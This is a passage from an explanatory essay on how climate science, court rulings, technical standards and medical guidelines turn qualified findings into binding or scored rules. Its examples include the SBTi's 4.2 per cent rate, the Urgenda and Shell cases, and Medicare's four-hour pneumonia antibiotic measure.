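2. They compared nine scenarios or groups of scenarios. These included the middle half of the IPCC's low-overshoot set, two illustrative IPCC scenarios and the International Energy Agency's (IEA's) plan for net zero by 2050. They also included an older IEA scenario that the initiative had used for its weaker "well below 2°C" targets.
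3. They drew a corridor of acceptable carbon dioxide emissions from energy supply, industry, transport and buildings. No formula produced its edges. The team used the comparison "holistically and iteratively" to place them. They left out farming, forests, landfill and fluorinated gases, and counted emissions before any removal of carbon dioxide from the air.
4. They added methane and nitrous oxide, which they converted into carbon dioxide with the 100-year GWPs from the IPCC's fifth assessment.
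5. They took the upper edge of the corridor, which allows the most emissions, as the minimum for companies. Along that edge emissions fall 42 per cent from 2020 to 2030 and 90 per cent by 2050.
6. They divided 42 per cent by ten years to get 4.2 per cent a year, and the initiative applied that rate to individual companies.

The rate is linear, meaning that a firm subtracts 4.2 per cent of its *2020* emissions every year. A firm that emitted 100 units in 2020 may emit 95.8 units in 2021, 79 in 2025 and 58 in 2030. If it took 4.2 per cent off each previous year's figure instead, it would still emit 65 units in 2030. To get from 58 units in 2030 to the long-term target of 10 units in 2050, it would need to cut an average of 2.4 units a year.

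The SBTi's 42 per cent is close to the IPCC's 45 per cent, but the IPCC's figure covers net carbon dioxide from all sources and counts from 2010. The SBTi's covers several gases, before removals, from part of the economy, and counts from 2020. Chang and colleagues calculate that their pathways cut carbon dioxide by at least 40 per cent from 2010, which is five points below the IPCC's central figure and at the bottom of its range. They attribute most of the gap to the models counting land emissions differently from companies.

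### What the percentage leaves out

At the fifth step, a single number replaced the range. For the emissions that the pathway covers, Chang and colleagues report that the IPCC's low-overshoot scenarios cut carbon dioxide by an average of 40 per cent between 2019 and 2030, with the middle half of the scenarios cutting it by 33 to 50 per cent. Applied directly to the example firm, that range would allow it to emit between 50 and 67 units in 2030, whereas its approved target is 58.

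The pathway gives the world at least a 50 per cent chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C, but the label earned by a company that follows it, "1.5°C-aligned", also leaves out the odds. SBTi's *Corporate Net-Zero Standard V2.0 Cross-Sector Pathway Documentation* (2025), a draft revision, reports that the typical low-overshoot scenario in the 2018 report had a 46 per cent chance of staying below 1.5°C in 2100. In the IPCC's newer set the figure is 38 per cent, mainly because scientists now estimate past emissions to be higher, but the label has not changed.

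A global average also became an instruction to each company. The scenarios don't imply that a steelmaker in India and an insurer in Switzerland should cut emissions by the same fraction. Chang and colleagues used global pathways because many companies emit in several countries, and acknowledged that this may sometimes be inadequate. The 2025 draft adds that the IPCC's assessment of scenarios does not explicitly require fairness between countries, so the burden on countries that have emitted little may be too heavy. A uniform percentage also benefits companies with high past emissions. If two firms make the same product and one emitted twice as much as the other in 2020, it is still allowed to emit twice as much in 2030.

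The company targets reflect differences between sectors better. Electricity can become clean much sooner than cement or aviation, and Chang and colleagues gave each sector its own share of the remaining carbon budget. Power companies must use a faster pathway, and companies with large emissions from land have a separate one. Most others may choose the general pathway, which the document calls "one-size-fits-all".

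Carbon removal was the last thing to drop out as climate findings became company targets. In the 2021 calculation, energy and industry emit 450 to 480 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 2020 and 2050, and deforestation adds about 55 billion. The total exceeds the budget of 500 billion, so the team assumed that someone removes 20 to 40 billion tonnes by 2050. Company targets rightly exclude removals, because firms could otherwise buy them instead of cutting emissions. But the targets still depend on removals that they do not require any company to make.

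Choosing the scenarios involves as much judgement as choosing the final percentage. For the 2025 draft, the SBTi started with the 97 low-overshoot scenarios in the IPCC's latest assessment and discarded those that relied on too much bioenergy, tree planting or underground storage of carbon dioxide. The limit on bioenergy alone removed 67 of them, and someone less worried about bioenergy would have kept a different set. Nineteen remained, most of them from three families of models, and the SBTi added the IEA's plan. The median cut for all greenhouse gases from 2020 to 2030 was 45 per cent, and the middle half of the scenarios ranged from 35 to 48 per cent. The SBTi published its reasons for the filters, along with its data and code, so readers can trace how it made the selection.

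### Whether companies with targets cut emissions

Using a single percentage let the SBTi recruit companies in bulk. Just over 1,000 companies had validated targets in October 2021, and the SBTi (2026) counted more than 11,000 in June 2026. According to *SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard version 2.0 published* (2026), a briefing by the London law firm Slaughter and May, companies, investors and campaigners generally treat the SBTi's net-zero standard as the benchmark for a credible net-zero commitment.

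The targets' effect on emissions is harder to establish. *Science-Based Targets: On Target?* (Giesekam, Norman and colleagues, 2021) followed 81 early adopters. Most of the targets were on track or already met, but just under half of the companies were behind on at least one, and progress was weakest on scope 3. The study had no comparison group, and the companies that volunteer are not typical. *Science-Based Carbon Emissions Targets* (Freiberg, Grewal and Serafeim, 2021) found that firms with a record of setting and meeting ambitious carbon targets were more likely to adopt science-based ones, so some of the cuts would probably have happened anyway.

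Some of the reported cuts may not have happened. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol lets companies report lower scope 2 emissions if they buy renewable energy certificates, each of which represents a quantity of clean electricity that someone else has generated. Earlier research suggested that these purchases rarely lead to new wind or solar power. Bjørn, Lloyd and colleagues (2022), in *Renewable energy certificates threaten the integrity of corporate science-based targets*, removed the certificates from the accounts of companies with approved targets. The companies' combined scope 2 emissions from 2015 to 2019 had appeared to fall fast enough for 1.5°C, but without the certificates they only barely matched a goal of well below 2°C. The researchers estimated that, if the trend continued, 42 per cent of the promised scope 2 cuts would bring no real reduction.

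The initiative could not detect this because, for its first decade, it validated whether companies' targets were sufficient without judging their results. SBTi's *Basis for Conclusions Report* (2026) acknowledges that the old model had no standard way to assess a company's progress over time.

### The 2026 change in the yearly cut

The rate of 4.2 per cent a year suited companies that started in 2020. The initiative expected companies that started later to reach the same 42 per cent cut by 2030, so they had to cut faster. A company that measured from 2025 had to cut 8.4 per cent a year, and one that measured from 2026 had to cut 10.5 per cent. By the same arithmetic, a 2028 start would have meant 21 per cent a year.

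In April 2026 the initiative replaced this calculation. In an appendix to version 1.3.1 of its Corporate Net-Zero Standard, the SBTi (2026) gives the new one, which spreads the cuts over all the years that remain until net zero:

yearly cut = total cut required by the net-zero year ÷ years left until the net-zero year

A company must cut its own direct emissions by 90 per cent by 2050. Starting from 2025, that is 3.6 per cent a year (90 ÷ 25), which the initiative raises to a minimum of 4.2 per cent. Emissions from purchased electricity must reach zero by 2040, which requires a cut of 6.7 per cent a year (100 ÷ 15).

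The next table uses the example of a firm whose emissions are all direct and stood at 100 units in 2025. The last row uses the draft method for version 2.0 of the standard, which the SBTi (2026) released for public comment in June. For most direct emissions, this method sets a straight-line path from the latest year's emissions to zero in 2050.

| Method | Yearly cut | Units allowed in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
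| Version 1.3, until April 2026 | 8.4% | 58 |
| Version 1.3.1, from April 2026 | 4.2% | 79 |
| Version 2.0, draft method | 4.0% | 80 |

The climate responds to cumulative emissions, and under version 1.3.1 the firm may emit a total of 437 units from 2026 to 2030, about 17 per cent more than the 374 allowed under version 1.3.

*After SBTi reset, some wonder if targets are still science-aligned* (2026), in the trade publication Trellis, reported that the initiative changed its rules on 14 April without warning and announced them publicly only on 29 April. In the article, Pierre-Victor Morales-Aubry of the Carbon Trust, a British consultancy, said the label "1.5°C-aligned" assumes warming would stay within that limit if every company set and met such a target, and "that might no longer be true". The article also contrasts the new rules with "IPCC recommendations" that "require" a 43 per cent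 cut in global emissions by 2030. The IPCC makes no such recommendation, but eight years after its 2018 report, even critics of a weaker rule were presenting a conditional finding as a requirement.

The SBTi (2026) replied that the old method had produced "increasingly prohibitive" rates, and that the 2050 deadline and the 4.2 per cent minimum were unchanged. The reply is accurate, but newcomers had been required to cut at twice the minimum rate, so the minimum no longer affected them. The version history in SBTi's *Corporate Net-Zero Standard version 2* classes the change as "non-substantive", which is hard to accept because the revision halved the cut some companies must make by 2030.

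The practical argument for lowering the rate is stronger. Erin Williamson of the consultancy Trio told Trellis that five to ten of its clients had recently abandoned the process because of the steep cuts, and a target does not reduce emissions if companies refuse to set it. But the old rate had climbed because the world had not made the cuts in the scenarios. The SBTi calculated that carbon dioxide emissions in 2023 were 7.3 billion tonnes higher than the average in its 19 chosen scenarios. When it lowered the rate, it could have dropped the claim that the rate matched 1.5°C, but it kept the claim.

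The SBTi also argues that a company whose emissions have risen must make up for the increase, but whether it has to depends on its base year. Under the April formula, a firm whose direct emissions were 100 units in 2020 and 120 in 2025 must cut them to 58 units in 2030 if its base year is 2020, but only to about 95 if its base year is 2025. The draft method for version 2.0 always starts from the latest complete year, regardless of earlier emissions, and would allow the firm 96 units.

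With this change, the formula for the yearly cut also now depends on the net-zero date rather than the IPCC finding about 2030. The 45 per cent figure is reflected only in the 4.2 per cent minimum, and the draft method for most direct emissions omits that minimum.

### The current standard

According to the SBTi's *Main Changes Document* (2026), version 2.0 was published on 11 June 2026 and takes effect on 31 January 2027. Companies may keep submitting targets under version 1.3.1 until 31 January 2028, so the older version is still the one in use in late 2026.

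Version 2.0 treats companies differently according to size and location. Larger firms, mostly in richer countries, must set scope 3 targets, which are optional for smaller firms, mostly in poorer countries. Companies set separate targets for scope 1 and scope 2, and a firm with long-lived equipment such as kilns can plan around its replacement dates. These changes restore some of the sector and regional differences that the single percentage removed.

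Other changes loosen the standard. A long-term net-zero target, which version 1 required, is now optional. The SBTi says companies pursue their targets on a "best-efforts basis", using every available means to cut emissions and dealing with obstacles as they arise. However, from 2035, larger companies must support some carbon removal, which will finally make someone responsible for part of the removal that the scenarios assume.

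A company that chooses an emissions target for its electricity must now use the physical emissions of the grid that supplies it, so certificates no longer lower its reported figure. This change answers much of the criticism by Bjørn and colleagues. But a company may instead choose a target for its share of low-carbon electricity, and certificates still count towards that, subject to limits on where the power comes from and how old the plant is.

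Hans and Mooldijk (2026) review the new version in *The SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard v2.0*, written for the NewClimate Institute, a climate policy research organisation. They consider it a mature framework but think it offers so many options that firms in the same industry could hold the same approval for very different promises. They point out that this already happened under version 1.3, when the fast-fashion company Shein received 1.5°C validations like those of H&M, despite large differences in the integrity of their climate strategies. They also regret that the initiative dropped a draft rule requiring large electricity users to match their consumption with clean power hour by hour, and made the practice voluntary.

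The initiative answers that companies differ in their circumstances and influence, and that a voluntary scheme avoids raising barriers to early action. In June it asked the public for evidence on hourly matching. Respondents to its consultations on the standard had an interest in flexibility. The SBTi reports that 75 per cent of the 857 survey responses to the first round came from industry, 10 per cent from civil society and 4 per cent from academia, and that 93 per cent of respondents were in high-income countries. Academics were a small part of the consultation on a "science-based" standard, though the figures do not prove that companies wrote the rules, which an independent council approves.

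Version 2.0 also introduces a requirement for companies to report their progress at the end of each five-year target to a body that the SBTi recognises. Larger companies need outside assurance of their data. The SBTi first called this step a "performance assessment" but renamed it an "end-of-cycle assessment" to avoid overstating the role of the checking body. Under the draft method, that body would compare only the target year's emissions with the target. A firm that emitted 100 units every year until 2029 and met its target of 80 in 2030 would pass, just like a firm that had cut steadily to 80, although the first firm would have emitted 40 units more in total.

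## How scientific findings and technical standards gain legal force

The SBTi can refuse to approve a company's target, but it cannot fine the company, because its standard is voluntary. Findings and standards gain legal force when someone with legal authority adopts them, usually by one of four routes.

| Route | Who decides | What becomes binding |
|---|---|---|
| A court uses a report as its benchmark | Judges | An order against the losing party |
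| A law refers to a standard | Legislators or a government agency | The standard's text, for everyone the law covers |
| A harmonised standard supports an EU law | EU legislators set the aims, and standards bodies write the details | The aims (the standard is one way to show compliance) |
| A guideline serves as evidence of negligence | A judge or jury, after hearing experts | The result of that one case |

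### Urgenda and the 25 per cent order

In 2013 Urgenda, a Dutch environmental foundation, sued the Netherlands for doing too little about climate change. It wanted the state to cut greenhouse gas emissions to 40 per cent below 1990 levels by 2020, or at least 25 per cent below.

A box in chapter 13 of the IPCC's 2007 report on cutting emissions showed that developed countries, as a group, would need to be 25 to 40 per cent below 1990 levels by 2020 to keep greenhouse gases at 450 parts per million. That concentration offered a good chance of limiting warming to 2°C. The range covers several ways of sharing the work between rich and poor countries, so its width partly reflects different ideas of fairness. According to a note under the box, the ranges did not imply political feasibility. Governments had not approved the box line by line because it was not in the Summary for Policymakers.

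Governments later gave the range more authority. At the Cancún climate conference in 2010, the parties to the Kyoto Protocol quoted it and urged developed countries to raise their targets to match it. They repeated the call at later conferences, but none of these resolutions was legally binding.

In 2015 the Hague District Court ordered a cut of at least 25 per cent. An appeal court upheld the order in 2018, and the Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2019) made it final. The Supreme Court started from the European Convention on Human Rights, which obliges states to take suitable measures against real and immediate threats to people's lives and homes. Courts interpret the Convention partly by looking for common ground among states, which can include non-binding agreements. The Supreme Court found it in the conference resolutions.

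The Dutch government objected that the range applied to developed countries as a group, not to each one. The judges answered that every country is responsible for its own share. The government had aimed for 30 per cent until 2011, and it never explained why the 20 per cent it later adopted as part of an EU target was enough.

The order used the bottom of the range because judges' powers are limited. The District Court held that it could not demand more than 25 per cent without taking over decisions that belong to the government. The Supreme Court agreed that judges may step in only in clear-cut cases, when a state falls below the minimum of its fair share. The 25 per cent was therefore a legal minimum rather than an estimate of the right cut for the Netherlands, and the state remained free to do more and to choose its methods.

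The judges noted that the temperature limits were estimates and that dangerous climate change might come sooner, and they treated this uncertainty as a reason to cut emissions more. The state also argued that the IPCC's 2013–14 assessment had replaced the 2007 range. But the newer report had no figures for 2020, and 87 per cent of its scenarios for reaching the 2°C goal relied on removing carbon dioxide from the air. No technology could do that on the necessary scale, so the judges kept the twelve-year-old range.

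Checking compliance with the order depended on how officials counted emissions. In 2018 they projected a cut of 23 per cent by 2020, with a range of 19 to 27 per cent, which was much larger than the cut they had projected at the time of the first judgment. Most of the increase came from a new method that raised the estimate of 1990 emissions, so the same later emissions counted as a larger cut. In 2020, when the pandemic reduced energy use, the country's emissions were about 25 per cent below the 1990 level.

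### Two judgments on Shell

Milieudefensie (the Dutch branch of Friends of the Earth) and other groups sued Shell in 2019. Dutch law makes people liable if they breach an unwritten standard of care. Cleary Gottlieb's *Milieudefensie v Shell* summarises the claimants' argument that the Paris Agreement's temperature goal, and the science behind it, help define that standard.

In May 2021 the District Court ordered Shell to cut its group's net carbon dioxide emissions to 45 per cent below 2019 levels by 2030. The court had found wide agreement that global emissions needed to fall by 45 per cent from 2010 levels, the IPCC's central figure from 2018. It applied that percentage to one company and used a later baseline year. Shell had to achieve the cut in its own emissions, but had to make a significant best effort to cut those of its suppliers and customers.

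The Hague Court of Appeal (2024) set aside the order against Shell in November 2024 but did not free the company of responsibility. According to Milieudefensie's summary, the judges ruled that protection from dangerous climate change is a human right that large polluters have a duty to respect. They rejected the order for Shell's own operations because the company already planned cuts at least as deep, so no breach was imminent.

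That left the emissions from customers burning Shell's products, about 95 per cent of the total. The judges held that a global average reduction does not determine how much one company must cut. If Shell sells gas to a power station that used to burn coal, for example, Shell's reported emissions rise while global emissions fall. The judges also looked for a percentage specific to oil and gas, but the published pathways varied too much to support one. Taylor Wessing's *Will the judgment of the Court of Appeal mark a pivotal shift* (2024) sums up the result as a duty to reduce emissions without a specific percentage.

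The judges also doubted that an order would work, an argument that Loyens & Loeff's *Background of the Shell litigation* calls central to their reasoning. Shell resells a lot of fuel that other companies produce. It could meet a target by giving up some of that trade, but other traders would then sell the same fuel to the same customers.

The claimants can fairly reply that a duty without a number is hard to enforce, because Shell can always maintain that it is doing enough. They can also point out that the courts in Urgenda applied a range for a group of countries to one of them. But governments had endorsed that range year after year, and a treaty set out principles for dividing the effort among countries. Nobody has agreed how to divide it among companies. The Dutch state had also failed to justify doing less, whereas Shell disputed the percentage itself.

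Milieudefensie took the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which heard it on 22 May 2026. Milieudefensie (2026) told the judges that imposing a percentage cut in emissions has a solid legal basis. Shell argued that lawmakers, not courts, should set limits on companies, according to Insurance Journal's *Shell in Top Dutch Court Fight Over Call to Slash Emissions* (2026). Donovan's *Big Oil on Trial* (2026), an article on a website critical of Shell, reported that the case was still open in mid-October. Chambers' *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026) forecasts an opinion from the court's independent adviser, the Advocate General, by the end of March 2027 and a ruling between April and September 2027.

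A French court has since ordered TotalEnergies to account for its customers' emissions and tighten its climate policies, according to Euronews' *Paris court orders TotalEnergies to account for customers' emissions* (2026). In the Netherlands, Greenpeace won an order in early 2026 that gives the state eighteen months to set binding emissions targets for the whole economy, in line with the Paris Agreement. On 24 November an appeal court kept the order in force during the state's appeal, except for aviation and shipping, according to Dagblad010's *Hof* (2026). Ordering a government to set its own targets can give officials a number to check without judges having to choose it.

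### The International Court of Justice on 1.5°C

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's highest court, answered questions from the General Assembly about states' duties on climate change. The opinion is not binding, but all fifteen judges supported it, and it carries substantial legal and political weight, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *The International Court of Justice confirms the obligations and consequences*.

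The ICJ relied primarily on IPCC reports for the science. In the text published by the United Nations, the judges noted that the participants agreed these reports were the best available science. According to Carbon Brief's *ICJ*, the judges had also met privately with the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, and eight other climate scientists. They kept many of the IPCC's qualifiers. For instance, they wrote that human influence was "very likely" the main driver of sea level rise since 1971, and they expressed "high confidence" that climate change has caused substantial damage to ecosystems.

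The Paris Agreement commits countries to keep warming "well below" 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. The judges went further than this wording and called 1.5°C the "scientifically based consensus target" and the parties' agreed primary goal. They relied on decisions that governments had adopted at climate conferences in 2021 and 2023, because later agreements between the parties can settle what a treaty means. Governments had made 1.5°C the main goal through these decisions. The IPCC had supplied evidence about the harm at different temperatures, including a finding that even 1.5°C is not "safe" for most nations.

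The ICJ held that the temperature goal applies to the parties collectively, and it did not divide the goal into national percentages. It also held that each country must prepare, communicate and maintain its own climate pledge and use its best efforts to carry it out. IISD's *ICJ Sets Legal Benchmark for Climate Action* highlights the judges' view that countries do not have complete freedom over what their pledges contain.

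### Laws that refer to a standard

Legislators can also give a technical document legal force by naming it in a law, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. If a safety regulation names an engineering code for boilers, the code binds boiler owners as if the government had written it.

A fixed reference names one edition of a standard. US federal agencies have to use fixed references, so when a committee revises a standard, the old edition stays in force until the agency amends its rule. A dynamic reference means whichever edition is current. In climate accounting, the Kyoto Protocol's value for methane's warming potential was fixed, while the one in IFRS S2 normally changes with each new IPCC assessment. Some rules for AI refer to the "state of the art", which is a dynamic reference to changing practice instead of a document.

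A fixed reference can leave people following outdated science, but a dynamic one lets a private committee change the law without a vote. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court considered the second problem in *Protz v. Workers' Compensation Appeal Board* (2017). A 1996 state law required doctors to rate injured workers' impairment using the "most recent edition" of a guide by the American Medical Association. Workers rated below 50 per cent could lose their total disability status, which limited how long they received benefits. A doctor rated Mary Ann Protz, who had injured her knee, at 10 per cent under the sixth edition, which did not exist when legislators passed the law.

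The judges struck the provision down because the legislature had handed its power to a private body without setting limits. In 2018 legislators responded by naming the sixth edition in the law and lowering the threshold to 35 per cent. This restored the guide that doctors had used for Protz, but this time legislators knew what it contained when they chose it.

### Harmonised standards in the European Union

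EU product laws usually state only general safety aims, called essential requirements, such as that a toy must not endanger the child who plays with it. The European Commission then asks one of three European standards bodies to write the technical details, checks the result and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A product that follows this harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities must assume it meets the requirements the standard covers unless there is evidence that it does not.

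A manufacturer may ignore the standard and prove in another way that its product is safe, but that is usually slower and more expensive, and an inspector may not accept the proof. Most manufacturers therefore follow the standard.

The EU's Court of Justice had to decide the legal status of harmonised standards in *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (2016). James Elliott had built a youth centre in Dublin on crushed stone from Irish Asphalt. The stone contained pyrite, a mineral that swells when it reacts with air and water, and the swelling cracked the building. The repairs cost about €1.5 million. The Irish courts needed to know what a European standard for such stone meant, but the EU judges first had to decide whether they had authority to interpret a text written by a private body.

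The EU Court of Justice ruled that it could interpret the standard, because a harmonised standard with a published reference forms part of EU law. The Commission requests such a standard and supervises its development, and publication of the reference gives it legal effects. The judges also held that the Irish court could use evidence other than the standard's own tests to decide whether the stone met the specification. The presumption of conformity did not settle whether the stone was good enough under the contract, so a supplier with a compliant product can still lose a contract dispute with a customer.

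If harmonised standards are part of the law, people have a strong case for reading them for free. But standards bodies hold copyright in them and usually sell them. Public.Resource.Org, an American non-profit that publishes legal texts, and the Irish group Right to Know asked the Commission for four standards, three of them on toys. The Commission refused, citing copyright, and a lower EU court agreed.

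In *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission* (2024), the Court of Justice overturned the Commission's refusal to disclose harmonised standards. It found an overriding public interest in disclosure because people must be able to find out what the law expects of them. It did not decide whether copyright in harmonised standards is valid. A US federal appeals court had similarly ruled in 2023 that Public.Resource.Org could post standards that agencies had incorporated into law, because non-commercial copying of this kind is fair use.

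Standards bodies object to free access because sales of the documents pay for the committees that write and update them. If that income disappears, governments or the companies on the committees will have to pay, and companies that pay may gain more influence over the text. These judgments let a small toy maker read the rules, but they do not settle who should pay for writing them.

### Guidelines in negligence cases

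A patient who sues a doctor for negligence must show that the care fell below the standard the law expects. Under the test English courts have used since *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would have accepted the treatment. Since *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), judges may reject such an opinion if it has no logical basis.

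A guideline does not replace this test. Expert witnesses usually present it to the court, explaining what the panel recommended and whether it applied to the patient. In *Price v Cwm Taf University Health Board* (2019), a patient sued over keyhole surgery on his arthritic knee, a procedure that national guidance advised against in most cases. The judge held that departing from the guidance called for an explanation but did not in itself prove negligence, and the patient lost.

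Professional guidance can also count against a doctor. Nadine Montgomery was a small woman with diabetes, and her doctor did not tell her of a 9 to 10 per cent risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. The baby suffered severe brain damage. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court ruled in her favour and held that doctors must tell patients about material risks. The judges drew on the General Medical Council's guidance to show that the profession already expected this.

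American evidence suggests that patients' lawyers use guidelines more than doctors' lawyers do. *Practice Guidelines and Malpractice Litigation* (Hyams, Brandenburg and colleagues, 1995) reviewed 259 claims from two insurers and found that guidelines played a part in 17. They helped to implicate the doctor in 12 and to defend the doctor in 4. The numbers are small and three decades old, and they would miss cases that never became claims because the doctor had followed a guideline.

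In the 1990s, Maine let doctors in four specialties cite compliance with approved guidelines as a defence, but barred patients from using a breach of the same guidelines against them. Doctors hardly ever used the defence. The rule was also lopsided, since a recommendation reliable enough to clear a doctor who follows it should at least be relevant when a doctor ignores it.

Qualifiers in medical guidelines often come up in court because one side's lawyers have a reason to raise them. An expert witness for the doctor can point out that a recommendation was conditional, rested on weak evidence or did not cover the patient. An administrator who pays hospitals according to how often they follow a guideline does not usually hear that argument for each patient.

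### Whether legal force removes qualifiers

Law can seem to strip the qualifiers from science, because an order has to state what someone must do. In the 2021 Shell judgment, the court turned the IPCC's middle range for the global cut in carbon dioxide, 40 to 60 per cent, into a single figure for one company. When the IPCC later calculated the cut from 2019 instead of 2010, its central figure was 48 per cent and its range was 36 to 69 per cent.

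The order did include its own qualifiers. It let Shell count net emissions and choose its methods, and it required only best efforts on customers' emissions. These qualifiers concerned what was fair to demand of Shell, and they did not replace the lost ones about what the scientists had found.

Scientific findings do not automatically lose their qualifiers when they gain legal force, and judges can treat a qualifier as a reason not to impose a number. In the 2024 Shell judgment, the appeal judges applied the same law as the lower court, accepted that Shell had a duty and had the same power to issue an order. They still did not order a 45 per cent cut, partly because that figure was a global average.

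Keeping the qualifier left Shell with a duty that an inspector cannot check against a percentage. The Urgenda judges avoided this by using the lower end of a range that governments had already endorsed. That option was less readily available in Shell's case, because even if the District Court had used 40 per cent, the bottom of the IPCC's middle range, it would still have needed a reason to apply a worldwide figure to one company.

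The comparison is limited because it involves one dispute, and the appeal judges had more evidence about the oil and gas sector than the District Court did. Some qualifiers had also disappeared before any judge was involved. The conference resolutions that gave the Urgenda range its authority repeated the percentages but left out the IPCC's note about political feasibility.

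## How medical guidelines became scored measures, and what happened to patients

Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older and disabled people, uses performance measures that reduce a guideline to a percentage for each hospital or doctor. It covers too many patients to examine each departure from a guideline as a court would.

### From recommendation to score

Measure developers start by choosing one recommendation, ideally one that would be rated strong under GRADE. They define the denominator as all the patients who should receive the treatment, and the numerator as those of them who did. They also specify which patients to leave out of the denominator, such as those allergic to the drug.

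score = eligible patients who received the treatment ÷ all eligible patients

Medicare may then publish each hospital's score, pay hospitals for reporting their data, or pay more to hospitals that score well.

Exceptions are the hardest part of a guideline to score. Helen Burstin explains in *Clinical Guidelines* that a guideline with many exceptions may help a doctor at the bedside but is difficult to turn into a measure. Vague descriptions, such as patients at "high risk", cause the same problem. Clerks compile the scores from bills and charts, which often omit a doctor's doubt about the diagnosis, so developers favour exceptions that these records show.

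### The four-hour rule for pneumonia

In the early 2000s, US agencies and medical societies advised hospitals to give pneumonia patients their first antibiotics within eight hours of arrival. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, then studied whether faster treatment saved lives, using the records of more than 18,000 pneumonia patients aged 65 or over (Karras 2004, *Antibiotic Timing for CAP*). Among patients who received antibiotics within four hours, 11.6 per cent died within 30 days, compared with 12.7 per cent of those treated later. If speed caused the whole difference, hospitals would save one life for every 91 patients they treated sooner.

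Earlier treatment may not have caused the benefit. The researchers used old records and did not randomly assign patients to early or late treatment. Doctors recognise typical pneumonia faster than cases with confusing symptoms, and patients with confusing symptoms may be more likely to die for other reasons. Karras, an emergency physician, thought the benefit "negligible for practical purposes" but predicted that federal agencies would use the study to tighten the standard.

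The Infectious Diseases Society of America had recommended four hours in its 2003 guideline. CMS and the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, adopted the limit as a measure, which appeared in October 2003, five months before the study was published. Reporting began with patients treated from January 2004, and more than 98 per cent of US acute care hospitals supplied data to the programme.

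The denominator was all adults discharged with a diagnosis of pneumonia. NEJM Clinician pointed out that this included patients who had not been diagnosed when they were admitted. For example, suppose 100 breathless patients arrive at an emergency department. Doctors can see that 40 have pneumonia and treat them at once. The other 60 need tests that take six hours, and 20 of them turn out to have pneumonia. If the doctors wait for the tests, they score 40 out of 60, or 67 per cent. If they give all 100 patients antibiotics immediately, they score 60 out of 60. The 40 patients who took antibiotics unnecessarily do not affect the score, because they go home with a different diagnosis.

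Many hospitals adopted the University HealthSystem Consortium's goal of 90 per cent for such measures. Christopher Fee and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, asked whether an emergency department could reach it. According to HCPLive, they reviewed 152 adults who had counted towards the measure in 2005. Doctors had treated 99 of them (65.1 per cent) within four hours. Of the other 53 patients, 58.5 per cent had no final diagnosis of pneumonia. This presumably refers to the emergency department's diagnosis, since everyone in the measure had pneumonia on the discharge record. Only 43 per cent of the 53 had an abnormal chest X-ray, compared with 95 per cent of the patients treated in time.

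On these figures, the department would have scored only 80 per cent (121 of 152) even if it had given antibiotics within four hours to every patient it diagnosed with pneumonia. To reach 90 per cent, its doctors would have had to give early antibiotics to at least 16 patients they had not diagnosed with pneumonia.

### Whether the rule led to wrong diagnoses

Studies at two hospitals found signs that doctors were doing this. Kanwar, Brar and colleagues (2007), in *Misdiagnosis of community-acquired pneumonia and inappropriate utilization of antibiotics*, studied patients admitted to a Detroit hospital with a diagnosis of pneumonia. In the first half of 2003, before the four-hour guideline, 75.9 per cent still had that diagnosis at the end of their stay. In the first half of 2005, 58.9 per cent did.

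Admissions for pneumonia rose from 199 to 319. Confirmed cases rose from about 151 to 188, while cases that turned out to be something else rose from about 48 to 131. Doctors also started more antibiotics per patient. Deaths did not differ significantly. Kanwar and colleagues had no comparison hospital, so some of the change could have had other causes, such as a worse winter for other chest illnesses.

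*Antibiotic timing and errors in diagnosing pneumonia* (Welker, Huston and McCue, 2008) found a similar pattern among 548 patients at a Baltimore hospital. When the time limit for antibiotics fell from eight hours to four, the share of patients who met the researchers' criteria for pneumonia at admission dropped from 45.9 to 33.8 per cent. The average time to the first dose fell only from 167 minutes to 158, so diagnoses became less accurate while treatment was only slightly faster.

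Some reports of the harm were exaggerated. O'Reilly (2008) wrote in *CMS metric may prompt excessive antibiotic use* that doctors had become "39% more likely to misdiagnose" patients. But 39 per cent was the fall in the odds of meeting the criteria. The share of patients who did not meet them rose from 54 to 66 per cent, an increase of about a fifth.

O'Reilly also reported the opposing view. Dale Bratzler, who had helped to produce the research behind the rule, said the claim that it drove doctors to diagnose pneumonia "makes no sense at all". He pointed out that from 2005 hospitals could exclude patients whose doctors were unsure of the diagnosis, and that evidence from one hospital could not establish a systematic problem. Mark Metersky, who advised CMS on pneumonia, recalled that many patients had once waited six, eight or ten hours for antibiotics and that some had died.

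The best national evidence supports Bratzler. *Reporting Hospitals' Antibiotic Timing in Pneumonia* (Friedberg, Mehrotra and Linder, 2009) used a national survey covering 13,042 emergency visits by adults with respiratory symptoms between 2001 and 2005. Doctors diagnosed pneumonia in 10 per cent of visits before public reporting began and 11 per cent afterwards, and chance could easily explain the difference. They gave antibiotics in 34 per cent of visits before and 35 per cent after. Hospitals with high scores differed from the rest mainly in seeing all their patients sooner, whether or not the patients had trouble breathing. The researchers considered this a real improvement and found no support in their results for relaxing the rule.

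Their study has limits, some of which they acknowledge. They could not check whether any diagnosis was correct. The survey represents about 8 million visits a year, so a one-percentage-point rise would mean about 80,000 more pneumonia diagnoses, but the sample was too small to distinguish such a rise from chance. They also had no information on which hospitals earned money for high scores. An earlier study of a Medicare pilot that paid hospitals for performance found that those with better scores gave more antibiotics to people with heart failure or asthma, who did not need them. The rule may therefore have distorted care where hospitals pushed hard to meet it, without changing the national average much.

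### Six hours, and the lessons drawn

In April 2007 the National Quality Forum (NQF), which endorses health care measures, replaced the four-hour limit with a six-hour one, partly because the shorter limit had unintended consequences. CMS had to amend its payment rules before it could drop the old measure (Poyer 2008, *Change in Composition of the National Inpatient Hospital Quality Pneumonia Measure Set*, CMS memorandum). Hospitals therefore kept submitting four-hour data for patients discharged up to the end of 2008. The Infectious Diseases Society of America dropped the time limit and recommended only that patients receive the first dose in the emergency department.

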